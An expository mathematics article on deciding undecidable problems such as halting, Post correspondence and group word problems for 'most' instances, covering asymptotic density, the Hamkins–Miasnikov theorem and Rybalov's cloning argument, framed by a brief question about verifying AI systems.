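# Deciding the halting problem for most programs, and whether trained AI systems are typical cases

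## What it means to decide most instances of an undecidable problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. It is the best-known undecidable problem, meaning that no algorithm solves it for every program. This theorem, which grew out of Alan Turing's 1936 work, does not establish how many programs are hard to judge. Since the early 2000s, mathematicians have found that the answer depends heavily on the model of computation. In some models, a short algorithm decides halting for almost every program, while in others every algorithm fails on a fixed share of them. This matters for artificial intelligence because several writers have argued from the halting problem that nobody can verify what an AI system will do. Such an argument could be sound for programs in general but have little force for the programs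 that people build or train.

An *instance* of a decision problem is one input, here usually a program. A problem is *worst-case undecidable* when no single algorithm answers correctly on every instance. This definition does not rule out an algorithm that answers correctly on most instances.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose a procedure could decide, for any program and any input, whether the program halts. We could then write a program q that takes a program p and uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If the answer is "yes", q loops forever; if it is "no", q stops at once. When q is run on its own text, it halts exactly if the procedure's output is that it doesn't, so the procedure is wrong about q. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that neither this argument nor the word "halt" appears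 in Turing's paper, which proves that related problems are undecidable, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

For each proposed decider, the diagonal argument uses the decider itself to build one program on which it fails. Every decider must in fact fail on infinitely many programs, because if there were only finitely many failures, a programmer could add a table of the right answers and have a decider that never fails. But an infinite set of failures can still be sparse. There are infinitely many powers of two, for example, but only twenty of them are below a million. The diagonal argument doesn't establish whether the failures are as common as the odd numbers or as sparse as the powers of two.

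### Counting instances

To make "almost all" precise one needs a measure of size under which only finitely many instances have any given size. Let $B_n$ be the set of instances of size at most $n$. The share of a set $S$ up to size $n$ is

$$\rho_n(S) = \frac{|S \cap B_n|}{|B_n|},$$

and the *asymptotic density* of $S$ is the limit of this share as $n$ grows, if there is a limit. A set of density one is *generic* and a set of density zero is *negligible*.

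A share of inputs can go to zero very slowly: one that shrinks like $1/\ln n$ is still about 7% at size one million. The stricter notion of a *strongly generic* set therefore requires the share of inputs outside the set to shrink quickly, though authors differ on how quickly. Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic computability, Turing degrees, and asymptotic density*, require it to shrink exponentially fast. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, require only that it shrink faster than $1/n^k$ for every $k$, and find that this is enough for the same results.

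A density statement sometimes reveals nothing about a problem, as a construction by Jockusch and Schupp shows. The construction starts with any undecidable set $A$ of whole numbers, such as the code numbers of all halting programs, and writes each number $n$ as a string of $n$ zeros. The problem is then to decide whether a given string of zeros and ones consists only of zeros and has a length in $A$. An algorithm that answers "no" whenever the string contains a one, and otherwise gives no answer, is never wrong. It leaves only the all-zero strings unanswered, which are 21 of the 2,097,151 strings of length at most 20. Deciding the all-zero strings is equivalent to deciding $A$, so the problem is still undecidable, and the same algorithm works for every set $A$.

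The opposite encoding repeats each question across many strings. Let the string consist of $n$ zeros, then a one, then anything at all, and ask again whether $n$ is in $A$. For a fixed $n$, these strings make up a share $2^{-(n+1)}$ of all strings, which is small but positive, so an algorithm that answers on a generic set must answer on at least one of them. If its answers were always right, we could find out whether $n$ is in $A$ by running it on all these strings in parallel and waiting for the first answer. Since $A$ is undecidable, no such algorithm exists. The two problems contain exactly the same information but differ in how many instances carry each piece of it, and this difference explains much of the disagreement between results about the halting problem.

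### Giving no answer and giving a wrong one

An algorithm can fall short of a full solution by giving no answer or by giving a wrong one. Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch (2018) call these errors of omission and errors of commission in *Dense computability, upper cones, and minimal pairs*. A *partial decider* is an algorithm that is right whenever it answers but may give no answer. A problem is *generically decidable* if some partial decider answers on a generic set, and *coarsely decidable* if some algorithm always answers and is wrong only on a negligible set. Neither property implies the other.

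The following problem is coarsely but not generically decidable. Let $R_k$ be the set of positive whole numbers divisible by $2^k$ but not by $2^{k+1}$, so that $R_0$ contains the odd numbers and each $R_k$ has density $2^{-(k+1)}$. Let $S$ contain all of $R_k$ if program number $k$ halts and none of it otherwise. To decide whether a number $m$ in $R_k$ belongs to $S$, an algorithm can run program $k$ for $m$ steps and output "yes" if it has halted by then and "no" otherwise. If program $k$ halts after $t$ steps, the algorithm errs only on members of $R_k$ smaller than $t$, and if the program never halts, the algorithm makes no errors on $R_k$. Each $R_k$ therefore contributes finitely many errors, and since all the classes beyond $R_k$ together have density only $2^{-(k+1)}$, the errors have density zero. However, a partial decider that answered on a generic set would have to answer somewhere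 in every $R_k$, and would thereby solve the halting problem.

For the converse, Jockusch and Schupp construct a set that is generically decidable but on which every algorithm that always answers makes non-negligible errors. An endless procedure places numbers on a yes-list or a no-list, and the set is the yes-list. The procedure uses the class $R_e$ to make algorithm number $e$ fail. It reserves an initial stretch of $R_e$, at least half of it still unplaced, and runs algorithm $e$ on every number there while it goes on placing numbers beyond the stretch. If algorithm $e$ finishes with the whole stretch, the procedure places the remaining numbers contrary to its answers and reserves a longer stretch, again at least half unplaced. An algorithm that always answers is therefore wrong on at least half of each successive stretch, so its errors are not negligible. A generic algorithm can decide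 a given number by running the procedure until the number appears on one of the lists. It waits forever only if algorithm $e$ never finishes its current stretch, which leaves finitely many numbers in each class unplaced.

For verification the two kinds of failure are hardly interchangeable. A checker that now and then gives no verdict is a nuisance, while one that now and then certifies a bad program is a hazard, and the user cannot tell which certificates are the bad ones. There remains the worry that a partial decider keeps its user waiting, with no sign that the wait is pointless. Astor and colleagues show that this costs less than one might fear. If a partial decider answers on a share $r$ of instances, then for any margin $\varepsilon$ there is an algorithm that always stops, is right whenever it commits itself, outputs "don't know" elsewhere, and commits itself on a share of at least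 $r - \varepsilon$. (The margin cannot always be zero.)

They also trace algorithms that indicate when they have failed back to a question that Albert Meyer asked in the 1970s. The valid sentences of first-order logic form an undecidable set, and Meyer observed that the hope for automated theorem proving is that a reasonable fraction of the "interesting" sentences are still decidable. He then dropped the restriction to interesting sentences and asked what fraction of all sentences an algorithm can classify. Most later work has also considered all instances, so its results don't show what fraction of the interesting ones an algorithm can decide.

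### Why averaging the running time was not enough

Leonid Levin and Yuri Gurevich developed average-case complexity, a theory of typical difficulty, in the 1980s to explain why some problems that are very hard in the worst case are usually easy in practice. The usual example is the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time on specially constructed inputs but is fast on nearly every problem users give it.

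The obvious definition of efficiency on average, that the expected running time be bounded by a polynomial, is fragile because a harmless change of machine can turn an efficient algorithm into an inefficient one. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, give the example of an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on every input of length $n$ except one, on which it takes $2^n$. Since there are $2^n$ inputs, the exception adds just one step to the average. But if the algorithm is simulated on a machine that squares all running times, the exception alone contributes $2^{2n}/2^n = 2^n$ steps. Levin's definition fixes this by allowing slow inputs as long as slower ones are correspondingly rarer. In the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan use, an algorithm is polynomial on average if, for some constant $c > 0$, the chance that it runs for more than $T$ steps on an input of length $n$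 is at most a polynomial in $n$ divided by $T^c$.

If an algorithm runs forever on a single input of length $n$, its running time on that input exceeds every $T$. The input has some positive probability, so the chance of exceeding $T$ never falls below that probability, however large $T$ becomes, and Levin's bound fails. Average-case complexity therefore requires an algorithm that always stops with the right answer, and no such algorithm exists for an undecidable problem.

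Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues (2002), in *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks*, removed the restriction by no longer averaging over all inputs. They ask only whether a partial decider answers within a given time bound on a generic set of inputs. On the remaining inputs it may be slow or never stop, so the definition applies to both decidable and undecidable problems.

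Gilman and colleagues show that, for decidable problems, being fast generically does not imply being fast on average, or the reverse. An algorithm can be fast on all but a negligible set of inputs, and so pass the generic test, yet take so long on that set that it fails the average one. In the other direction, they consider a running time of $2^n$ on *every* input of length $n$, where each such input has probability $2^{-2n-1}$. This distribution makes long inputs so improbable that the running time counts as polynomial on average, although it is exponential on every input.

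### Where the idea came from: words in groups

The generic approach grew out of experience with software. In the 1990s, a team around Gilbert Baumslag was writing Magnus, a package for computing in infinite groups. Gilman and colleagues recall that simple strategies kept working on problems that were supposed to be very hard or even unsolvable.

The central problem of the field is the word problem. A group is described by a finite set of generators, which can be thought of as reversible moves, and a finite list of relations, which are sequences of moves that amount to doing nothing. A word is any sequence of generators and their inverses. The problem is to tell whether a given word equals the identity, meaning that it amounts to doing nothing. Pyotr Novikov and William Boone proved in the 1950s that for some groups no algorithm can do this.

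Kapovich and colleagues map the group onto a simpler one, a quotient, in which the word problem is easy. Such a map sends the identity to the identity, so if the image of a word is not the identity, neither is the word, and the algorithm outputs "no". If the image is the identity, the word may or may not be, and the algorithm gives no answer. Suppose a group has two generators, $a$ and $t$, and every relation contains $t$ and its inverse equally often. Then the algorithm can count the occurrences of $t$ in a word, subtract those of its inverse, and answer "no" if the result is not zero. This takes a single pass through the word.

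Reading a random word letter by letter is a random walk in the quotient group, and the test gives no answer only if the walk ends where it began. In an infinite quotient, the chance of this goes to zero as the word gets longer, at a rate that depends on the quotient. In the counting example, the walk takes place on the whole numbers, and the chance of ending at zero is about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$ for words of length $n$, or about 5.6% at length 100 and 0.56% at length 10,000. If the quotient contains a free group on two generators, where a letter cancels only when it is next to its own inverse, the walk has so many ways to move away from its starting point that the chance of return falls exponentially.

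Boone's group, whose word problem is undecidable, has such a quotient. Deleting all generators but one family leaves a free group, so a linear-time test decides the word problem on a strongly generic set of words. The undecidability comes from certain "special" words that simulate a computation, and random words rarely resemble them.

Kapovich and colleagues acknowledge how little this can mean. Any finitely generated group $G$ can be paired with a free group on two generators, and the method can then be applied to the combined group by mapping it onto the free part. The combined group's word problem is strongly generically linear, but only, in their words, "because we just erased all information about $G$". All the fast answers are "no". They add that a user may care about some special infinite set of inputs on which the method doesn't help.

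The method fails for a finitely presented group constructed by Charles Miller, because all of the group's nontrivial quotients have an unsolvable word problem. Some other generic algorithm might still work for that group. In *Algorithmically finite groups* (2010), Myasnikov and Osin built groups for which no generic algorithm exists, but these need infinitely many relations. In *Asymptotic density and the theory of computability* (2016), Jockusch and Schupp listed as a difficult open question whether such a group can be defined with finitely many relations.

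Coarse decidability, by contrast, is trivial to achieve here. In any infinite, finitely generated group, almost all words differ from the identity, so an algorithm that answers "no" to every word without reading it is wrong only on a negligible set. Jockusch and Schupp grant that coarse computability is "not of practical value in providing algorithms" but consider it useful as a measure of how computable a set is.

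### A complete example: the Post correspondence problem

The Post correspondence problem is an undecidable problem simple enough for the whole argument to fit on a page. An instance is a finite list of pairs of words $(u_1, v_1), \ldots, (u_n, v_n)$ over a fixed alphabet. If each pair is a domino with $u_i$ on the upper half and $v_i$ on the lower, the question is whether some row of dominoes, with repetitions allowed, spells the same word above and below. For the pairs $(a, ab)$ and $(ba, a)$ the answer is yes, because the first domino followed by the second gives $aba$ on both lines. Emil Post proved in 1946 that no algorithm answers the question for every list.

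Jockusch and Schupp present a partial decider that they take from a book by Myasnikov, Shpilrain and Ushakov. It checks whether any pair on the list has one word that is a prefix of the other, meaning that the longer word begins with the shorter. If no pair does, it outputs "no". Otherwise, it gives no answer.

The algorithm never gives a wrong answer. In any solution, the word spelled by the row begins with both the upper and the lower half of the leftmost domino, so one half must be a prefix of the other. Every solvable instance therefore contains a domino of the kind the algorithm looks for. If there is none, no domino can come first, and "no" is the correct answer.

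To measure how often the algorithm gives no answer, we can choose an instance uniformly at random from those of size at most $s$ over a two-letter alphabet. An instance has size at most $s$ if it has at most $s$ pairs and no word longer than $s$.

1. Fix the word $v_1$. It has at most $s + 1$ prefixes, counting the empty word and $v_1$ itself.
2. There are at least $2^s$ words that could stand in the place of $u_1$, since there are that many of length exactly $s$. The chance that $u_1$ is a prefix of $v_1$ is thus at most $(s+1)/2^s$.
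3. The chance that $v_1$ is a prefix of $u_1$ obeys the same bound, which gives $2(s+1)/2^s$ for the pair.
4. There are at most $s$ pairs, so the chance that any of them has the property is at most
$$\frac{2s(s+1)}{2^s}.$$

For $s = 5$ the bound exceeds one, so it is uninformative. It is 21% at $s = 10$, 840 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.08%, at $s = 20$, and below two in a million at $s = 30$. Because the denominator grows exponentially and the numerator only polynomially, the algorithm answers on a strongly generic set, and it runs in quadratic time.

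The algorithm never outputs "yes". Every solvable instance contains a prefix pair, so all the solvable instances lie in the negligible remainder that the algorithm leaves undecided. The problem is still undecidable on this remainder, because the prefix test identifies which instances belong to it, and an algorithm that decided those instances could be combined with the test to decide the whole problem. Someone who encodes a real question as a correspondence problem and hopes for a solution will be working inside the remainder.

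Some instances in the remainder are still easy to decide. *Undecidable properties of self-affine sets and multi-tape automata* (2014) contains the instance $(a, abb)$, $(bb, aa)$. The prefix test gives no answer, because $a$ is a prefix of $abb$. But the two words in each pair end in different letters, so no domino can come last, and the answer is "no". Adding more tests of this sort shrinks the remainder further, but by Post's theorem no finite collection of them can decide every instance in it.

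### The choice of size and weight

The figure of 0.08% for the correspondence problem depends on a way of counting instances in which the words get longer as the lists do. If the words have at most three letters and only the lists grow, the result is different. Over a two-letter alphabet there are 14 nonempty words of at most three letters, so a random pair consists of two identical words with probability 1/14. A list of 100 random pairs contains no such pair with probability $(13/14)^{100}$, about 0.06%. An identical pair is a solution by itself, so almost every instance is now solvable, whereas almost none was before. The problem is still generically easy, because looking for an identical pair settles almost every instance, but the prefix test, which settled nearly all instances under the first way of counting, now almost never gives an answer.

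Every claim about "most instances" depends on a *reference distribution*, the rule that fixes which instances count and with what weight. A *typical instance* is one with the properties that almost all instances have under a stated reference distribution. If no distribution is stated, the phrase has no definite meaning. Gilman and colleagues warn that artificial size functions easily produce surprising results, and they leave open what makes a size function reasonable. In group theory, even the choice of generators might matter, so Kapovich and colleagues count a problem as generically easy only if it is so for every finite set of generators.

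A distribution does not have to favour easy instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe one, due in this form to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, under which an algorithm that does well on average for any problem in the class NP would yield one that does well on every input. The choice of distribution matters just as much for the halting problem. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that an algorithm can decide halting for almost all Turing machines with a one-way infinite tape, if the machines are counted by their number of states. But if programs are counted as strings of bits in a suitably efficient language, every algorithm fails on a share of them that does not go to zero as length grows.

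## Turing machines on a one-way tape: almost all can be decided

The theorem of Hamkins and Miasnikov applies to a version of the Turing machine whose tape has an end, and the proof depends on that detail. Most of the theory can ignore it, and textbooks treat the choice between versions as a matter of convenience, because they can all compute the same functions.

### The machine and the count

*The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) uses Turing machines whose tape has a left-most cell and continues without end to the right. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1. A head stands over one cell at a time, starting at the left-most. The machine is always in one of $n$ ordinary states or in a separate halt state. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, whether the head moves one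 cell left or right, and which state comes next. The run ends when the machine enters the halt state, or when the head falls off the tape by trying to move left from the left-most cell. Hamkins and Miasnikov don't count falling off as halting.

A program is a table with one instruction for each combination of state and symbol, so it has $2n$ instructions. Each instruction names one of $n + 1$ next states, one of two symbols and one of two directions, which makes $4(n+1)$ possibilities. The number of programs with $n$ states is therefore

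$$(4(n+1))^{2n}.$$

There are 64 programs with one state, 20,736 with two, and about $10^{521}$ with a hundred. The reference distribution gives all programs with $n$ states the same weight, so drawing a program from it is the same as filling in each entry of the table independently at random. The question is whether the machine halts when it starts on a tape full of zeros.

As a warm-up, Hamkins and Miasnikov count the programs in which no instruction leads to the halt state. Such a program can never halt, and anyone can recognise it by reading through the table. A single instruction avoids the halt state with probability $n/(n+1)$, so all $2n$ of them do so with probability

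$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n} \to \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

A random program with $n$ states has an average of $2n/(n+1)$ instructions that lead to the halt state, which is below two however large the program gets. A program with a million states has two million instructions, and on average about two of them lead to the halt state.

### The theorem and the algorithm

Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that there is a set $B$ of programs with three properties:

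1. $B$ has asymptotic density one.
2. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given program belongs to $B$.
3. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given program in $B$ halts.

A single procedure decides whether a program is in $B$ and, if so, whether it halts. It runs the program until the machine halts, falls off the tape, or enters a state it has been in before. The procedure answers "yes" if the machine halts and "no" if it falls off, and it gives no answer if the machine repeats a state. $B$ is the set of programs that get an answer. The procedure always stops within $n$ steps, because a machine with $n$ states can't take $n$ steps without halting, falling off or repeating a state. It is therefore the most convenient kind of partial decider, one that indicates when it can't give an answer.

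A repeated state doesn't mean that the machine is in a loop. For example, a program might start in state 1, write a 1, move right and enter state 2, then move left and return to state 1. The procedure stops here without an answer. But the head is now reading a 1 where it first read a 0, so a different instruction applies, and that instruction may well be to halt. A loop is certain only if the whole configuration recurs: the state, the head position and the tape contents.

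### Why almost every program falls off

The proof combines two facts, one about states and one about the movement of the head.

First, a large program rarely repeats a state early. After some number of steps without a repetition, the machine has visited only a few of its $n$ states, and its next instruction is equally likely to name any state. The chance of reaching an old state or the halt state within any fixed number of steps $k$ therefore goes to zero as $n$ grows.

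The second is that, until a state repeats, the head is equally likely to move left or right at each step. When the machine enters a new state, it has not yet used either of that state's two instructions. Among all programs that agree on the run up to this point, exactly half move left next and half move right, whichever symbol is under the head. The head therefore performs a random walk that starts at the edge of the tape, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually steps over the edge with probability one. Half of all programs do so at their first instruction, as Gilman and colleagues point out in their account of the proof.

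To combine the two facts, we must fix the length of the walk before the size of the program. Suppose we allow a failure rate of 1% for each fact. A random walk of 6,400 steps stays on the tape with a probability of just under 1%. A program needs a little over two billion states to have less than a 1% chance of halting or repeating a state within that many steps. At least $0.99 \times 0.99$, or 98%, of the programs of that size therefore fall off the tape before they halt or repeat a state. The same reasoning works for any failure rate above zero, which proves the theorem.

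The paper also proves that the programs that fall off the tape have density one, so the halting programs have density zero. Coarse decidability is therefore as trivial here as it is for the word problem, since an algorithm can answer "does not halt" every time. Unlike that algorithm, the paper's procedure is never wrong. The density of the halting programs depends on the convention that falling off does not count as halting. If it did count, the halting programs would have density one, and the same procedure would work with its answers changed to match.

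### How slowly the share grows

Hamkins and Miasnikov don't work out how fast the share of settled programs approaches one. The following estimate is a new, unpublished calculation, but it needs little beyond the two facts in the proof.

Let $s_k$ be the probability that the random walk is still on the tape after $k$ steps. For large $k$ it is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi k)}$, a classical formula that *Persistence probabilities & exponents* (2012) includes in its survey of such problems. If the machine has repeated no state before step $k$, it has visited $k$ states by then, counting the one it started in. Step $k$ therefore leads to an old state with probability $k/(n+1)$ and to a new ordinary state with probability $(n-k)/(n+1)$. A program goes undecided if its first repetition comes at some step $k$ with the head still on the tape. Since direction and next state are independent, the undecided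 share is

$$U(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} s_k \cdot \frac{k}{n+1} \cdot \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{n-j}{n+1}.$$

When $n$ is large, the product is close to $e^{-k^2/2n}$. This is the arithmetic of the birthday problem, in which a shared birthday becomes likely once the number of people is comparable to the square root of the number of days. The first repetition likewise tends to come after a number of steps comparable to $\sqrt{n}$, and the head has by then had only that long to find the edge. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

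$$U(n) \approx \int_0^\infty \frac{k}{n}\, e^{-k^2/2n} \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi k}}\; dk = \frac{2^{1/4}\,\Gamma(3/4)}{\sqrt{\pi}}\, n^{-1/4} \approx 0.82\, n^{-1/4},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, the usual extension of the factorial to fractions. The approximation gives 26% at 100 states and 2.6% at a million. It is somewhat too high for small programs, as the values of the sum itself show:

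| States | Falls off the tape | Halts | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 58.9% | 12.5% | 28.6% |
| 100 | 74.6% | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 | 85.5% | 0.8% | 13.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 97.4% | 0.005% | 2.6% |

The undecided share is larger at ten states than at one. After that it falls, but it halves only when the number of states grows sixteenfold, and it doesn't drop below 1% until about 46 million states. For machines with a few states, the ones people study individually, the procedure leaves more than a quarter undecided.

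A share that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ also shrinks far more slowly than a strongly generic set requires. In *On the Generic Undecidability of the Halting Problem for Normalized Turing Machines*, Rybalov (2017) recalls his earlier result that no procedure can meet that requirement.

The estimate assumes that the head starts at the edge. *Fluctuations of Discrete-Time Random Walks* (2026) shows that if the head starts $x$ cells from the edge, the chance of survival is $x$ times as large, as long as $x$ is small compared with $\sqrt{k}$. For any fixed starting point this chance still goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the theorem still holds, but the percentages no longer apply. A random program with a million states first repeats a state after about 1,250 steps on average, and in that time a random walk typically strays about 35 cells. If the head started 200 cells from the edge, it would almost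 never reach the edge in that time, and the procedure would leave nearly every such program undecided.

### Other machines and harder problems

The proof relies on few features of the machine, so it also works for several other kinds. It works for any number of symbols, because a state the machine hasn't visited before has unused instructions whatever the alphabet. It also works for any number of tapes if a single head reads them all at once, since a column of cells then acts like one cell with a larger alphabet. Hamkins and Miasnikov also let the head move over a two-dimensional grid that fills a half-plane or a quarter-plane, where a random walk again crosses the edge with probability one.

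They also find a case without an edge: a two-dimensional grid that extends in every direction and has one broken cell, where the machine stops if the head lands on it. A random walk in the plane reaches any given cell with probability one, so almost every program reaches the broken cell before it repeats a state. In three dimensions, a random walk may never reach a given cell, so the argument would fail.

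The procedure also settles problems harder than halting, including FIN, which is to decide whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs, and COF, which is to decide whether it halts on all but finitely many. Both would remain undecidable even for an algorithm that could look up the answer to any halting question. Hamkins and Miasnikov decide both on a set of density one. They write the input number as a row of 1s and run the program on a tape containing only 1s. Almost every program falls off this tape before it repeats a state. By then it has inspected only finitely many cells, so it also falls off on every input long enough to cover those cells. It therefore halts on at most finitely many inputs, and the answer is "yes" for FIN and "no" for COF.

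Computability theorists rank undecidable problems by how much extra help an algorithm would need to solve them, and halting, FIN and COF are at three different levels. Simulating a program for the same few steps decides all three problems for almost all programs. This suggests that the procedure works by avoiding the computations that make these problems hard, and that its success depends more on the population of programs than on any feature of the halting problem.

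### The authors' own cautions

Hamkins and Miasnikov acknowledge that their proof depends on the head falling off the end of the tape. The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, or if a machine on a one-way tape can carry on after trying to leave it, for example by staying where it is. They call this unsatisfactory, "because one doesn't like results in computability theory to be sensitive" to the model. For every model, they have only the warm-up result that at least 13.5% of programs can be decided by reading the instruction table. They ask whether an algorithm could decide a majority in every model. For two-way tapes, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still listed as open whether the success rate could approach one.

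Their second caution is that density need not reveal how hard a problem is, as the all-zero strings showed. Two sets of numbers are *Turing equivalent* if an algorithm that could look up membership in either one could decide the other, so that they contain the same information. Hamkins and Miasnikov show that every set is Turing equivalent to sets of any density. Multiplying the $k$-th smallest member of a set by $k$ gives a set of density zero, because the $k$-th new number is at least about $k^2$, so no more than about a thousand members lie below one million. Dividing the $k$-th new number by $k$ recovers the original set. The complement of the new set has density one and contains the same information, and adding regular blocks of numbers produces the densities in between.

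The third caution is about what to count as a program. In a language such as C++, most strings of characters contain syntax errors and don't compile. One can exclude these strings or treat them as programs that do nothing. The choice doesn't matter for most theoretical purposes, but it does here, because if they count, almost every program is trivial and the interesting ones form a set of density zero. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, reports a proof that the share of strings that are valid programs goes to zero as the strings get longer, even in a language with only eight characters where the only possible error is unmatched brackets.

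Valmari also describes SpaciousC++, a language built to make the point. A SpaciousC++ program runs like an ordinary C++ program if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts at once. The language can express everything C++ can, since a programmer can put the required spaces in front of any C++ program. Yet a tester can decide halting for almost every text in the language just by checking for the spaces.

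### What the settled programs compute

Valmari uses the phrase "an anomaly stealing the result" for such cases, where a theorem is true for a reason that has little to do with the question. He suggests that the theorem of Hamkins and Miasnikov is another example. The comparison is a little harsh, because the one-way tape is a common model that nobody designed to make halting easy, and giving equal weight to every instruction table of the same size is the obvious way to count. The theorem is therefore a counterexample to the idea that an undecidable problem must be hard on a large share of its instances, but it is much weaker as evidence about programs that do some work.

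The procedure only decides runs in which the machine enters each state at most once. Such a run contains no loops and ends within $n$ steps. Programs that do anything substantial repeat the same instructions many times. For example, a program could check the even numbers greater than two in turn and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The machine returns to the same states for each new number, so the procedure stops almost immediately without an answer.

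As with the Post correspondence problem, halting is still undecidable on the instances the procedure does not cover. Hamkins and Miasnikov compare this to a black hole, because all the difficulty lies in a very small region and the instances outside it are easy.

The estimate above also implies that the procedure stops after an average of about 4.3 steps for a random program with 100 states and about 53 steps for one with a million. Each step uses one instruction, so in the larger case the procedure decides after using about 53 of the two million instructions. The rest of the table could contain anything, including a correct program for some useful task, without changing the result, because the machine never reaches those instructions.

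Experiments on very small machines give similar results under slightly different rules. Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2011), in *Program-size versus Time complexity*, ran all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols on 21 different inputs. These machines have no halt state and stop only by leaving the tape, which half of them do at the first step. The most common function returns its input unchanged. Of the 1,055 machines that compute it, 1,024 do so by leaving at once without altering the first cell. Even the two slowest machines that stopped, which took 8,388,605 steps on the largest input, ended by reproducing it.

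Wolfram, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, enumerated the same machines with binary inputs. He found that 2,017 of them stop on every input and that these compute only 189 different functions, most of which return values close to the input. He also noticed that a typical machine's running times across different inputs don't follow the pattern of a random walk with an edge. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, which is about choosing a random program for a fixed input. A two-state machine also runs out of new states after one step, and from then on its moves no longer resemble coin tosses. The random walk explains why large random machines do so little, but the smallest machines do little partly because they have only two states.

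## Other ways of counting Turing machines, and why undecidability returns

On a one-way tape, the procedure of Hamkins and Miasnikov fails on a share of programs that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. A better algorithm may exist, but no algorithm can make the undecided share shrink arbitrarily fast, because the large programs include copies of every small one. Alexander Rybalov used these copies in *On the strongly generic undecidability of the halting problem* (2007) to prove that no partial decider for halting answers on a strongly generic set of programs. Astor (2014), in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, notes that the proof holds for every model of Turing machine, so it also covers machines with a two-way tape.

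### How cloning works

Let $M$ be a Turing machine with $k$ states. To make a *clone* of $M$ with $n$ states, we copy the instructions of $M$ into the first $k$ rows of a larger table and fill the other $n - k$ rows in any way. The copied instructions lead only to the first $k$ states and the halt state, so the clone never enters the added states and does exactly what $M$ does. The added rows are dead code, like Valmari's example of a block in a C++ program that runs only if 1 equals 0.

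A program with $n$ states has $2n$ instructions with $4(n+1)$ possibilities each, and being a clone of $M$ fixes $2k$ of them. The clones of $M$ therefore make up a share

$$\frac{(4(n+1))^{2(n-k)}}{(4(n+1))^{2n}} = (4(n+1))^{-2k}$$

of all programs with $n$ states. If $M$ has two states, this is about one program in 27 billion at $n = 100$ and one in 257 trillion at $n = 1{,}000$. These shares are tiny, but for a fixed $M$ they shrink only polynomially, and a strongly generic set may leave out only a share that shrinks faster than that.

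Suppose that a partial decider $D$ answers on a strongly generic set.

1. The share of $n$-state programs on which $D$ gives no answer eventually falls below every inverse power of $n$, and so below $(4(n+1))^{-2k}$.
2. From that size on, the unanswered programs are too few to include all the clones of $M$. $D$ therefore answers on at least one clone.
3. We don't know which clone that is, but we can generate the clones of all sizes, run $D$ on them in parallel and wait for the first answer.
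4. $D$ is never wrong, and the clone halts exactly if $M$ does, so the answer is also right for $M$.

This would decide halting for every $M$, which is impossible, so $D$ doesn't exist. The assumption about $D$ was strong. For example, if $D$ left less than $2^{-n}$ of the $n$-state programs undecided, then for every five-state machine it would have to answer on at least one clone with just 85 states.

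Astor describes Rybalov's theorem as applying to sets whose share approaches 1 exponentially fast, but the argument also works under the weaker requirement of Gilman and colleagues.

The argument also gives a lower bound on failure. For every partial decider there is some machine $M$ such that the decider answers on none of $M$'s clones, so the undecided share is at least $(4(n+1))^{-2k}$ at every size from $k$ up. But $M$ depends on the decider and may have many states. The theorem is compatible with a decider that fails on a share of only $1/n^{100}$, which at a thousand states is one program in $10^{300}$. Nobody drawing programs at random would ever notice such failures, so the theorem is a weak practical obstacle. It mainly shows that the halting problem is unlike the Post correspondence problem, for which a simple test answers on a strongly generic set.

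### Properties of the computed function

Rice's theorem extends undecidability from halting to every nontrivial property of the function that a program computes. A property is nontrivial if some computable functions have it and others don't. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, proved an analogue of the theorem for strongly generic sets. Cloning shows why such an analogue should hold.

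The usual proof of Rice's theorem starts with a function $f$ that has the property and assumes that the function defined on no input lacks it. (Otherwise, we can work with the opposite property.) Given a machine $M$, we build a machine that saves its input, runs $M$ on a blank tape and, if $M$ halts, computes $f$ on the saved input. The new machine computes $f$ if $M$ halts, and otherwise never produces an output. So if we know whether its function has the property, we know whether $M$ halts.

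All clones of the new machine compute the same function, so they either all have the property or all lack it. A partial decider that answered on a strongly generic set would answer for at least one clone, and the same parallel search would find that answer. This applies to FIN and COF, the problems of deciding whether a program halts on only finitely many inputs and whether it halts on all but finitely many. Both are undecidable on every strongly generic set, although for machines with a one-way tape, a short simulation decides both on a generic set.

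### Generic amplification and stronger grades of undecidability

Myasnikov and Rybalov turned cloning into a general method, *generic amplification*. It starts with any undecidable problem and replaces each instance with a large set of equivalent instances, its clones, which an algorithm must be able to list. The encoding described earlier is a simple case, in which every string that begins with $n$ zeros and then a one stands for the question of whether $n$ is in $A$. The strength of the result depends on how common the clones are. If their share shrinks polynomially, the resulting problem is undecidable on every strongly generic set. If each instance's clones keep a fixed positive share, it is undecidable on every generic set, because a generic set leaves out only a share that goes to zero.

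Myasnikov and Rybalov call a problem *strongly undecidable* if it is undecidable on every strongly generic set, and *super-undecidable* if it is undecidable on every generic set. They show that some finitely presented semigroups have a super-undecidable word problem. A semigroup is like a group except that its elements need not have inverses, and its word problem is to decide whether two given words are equal.

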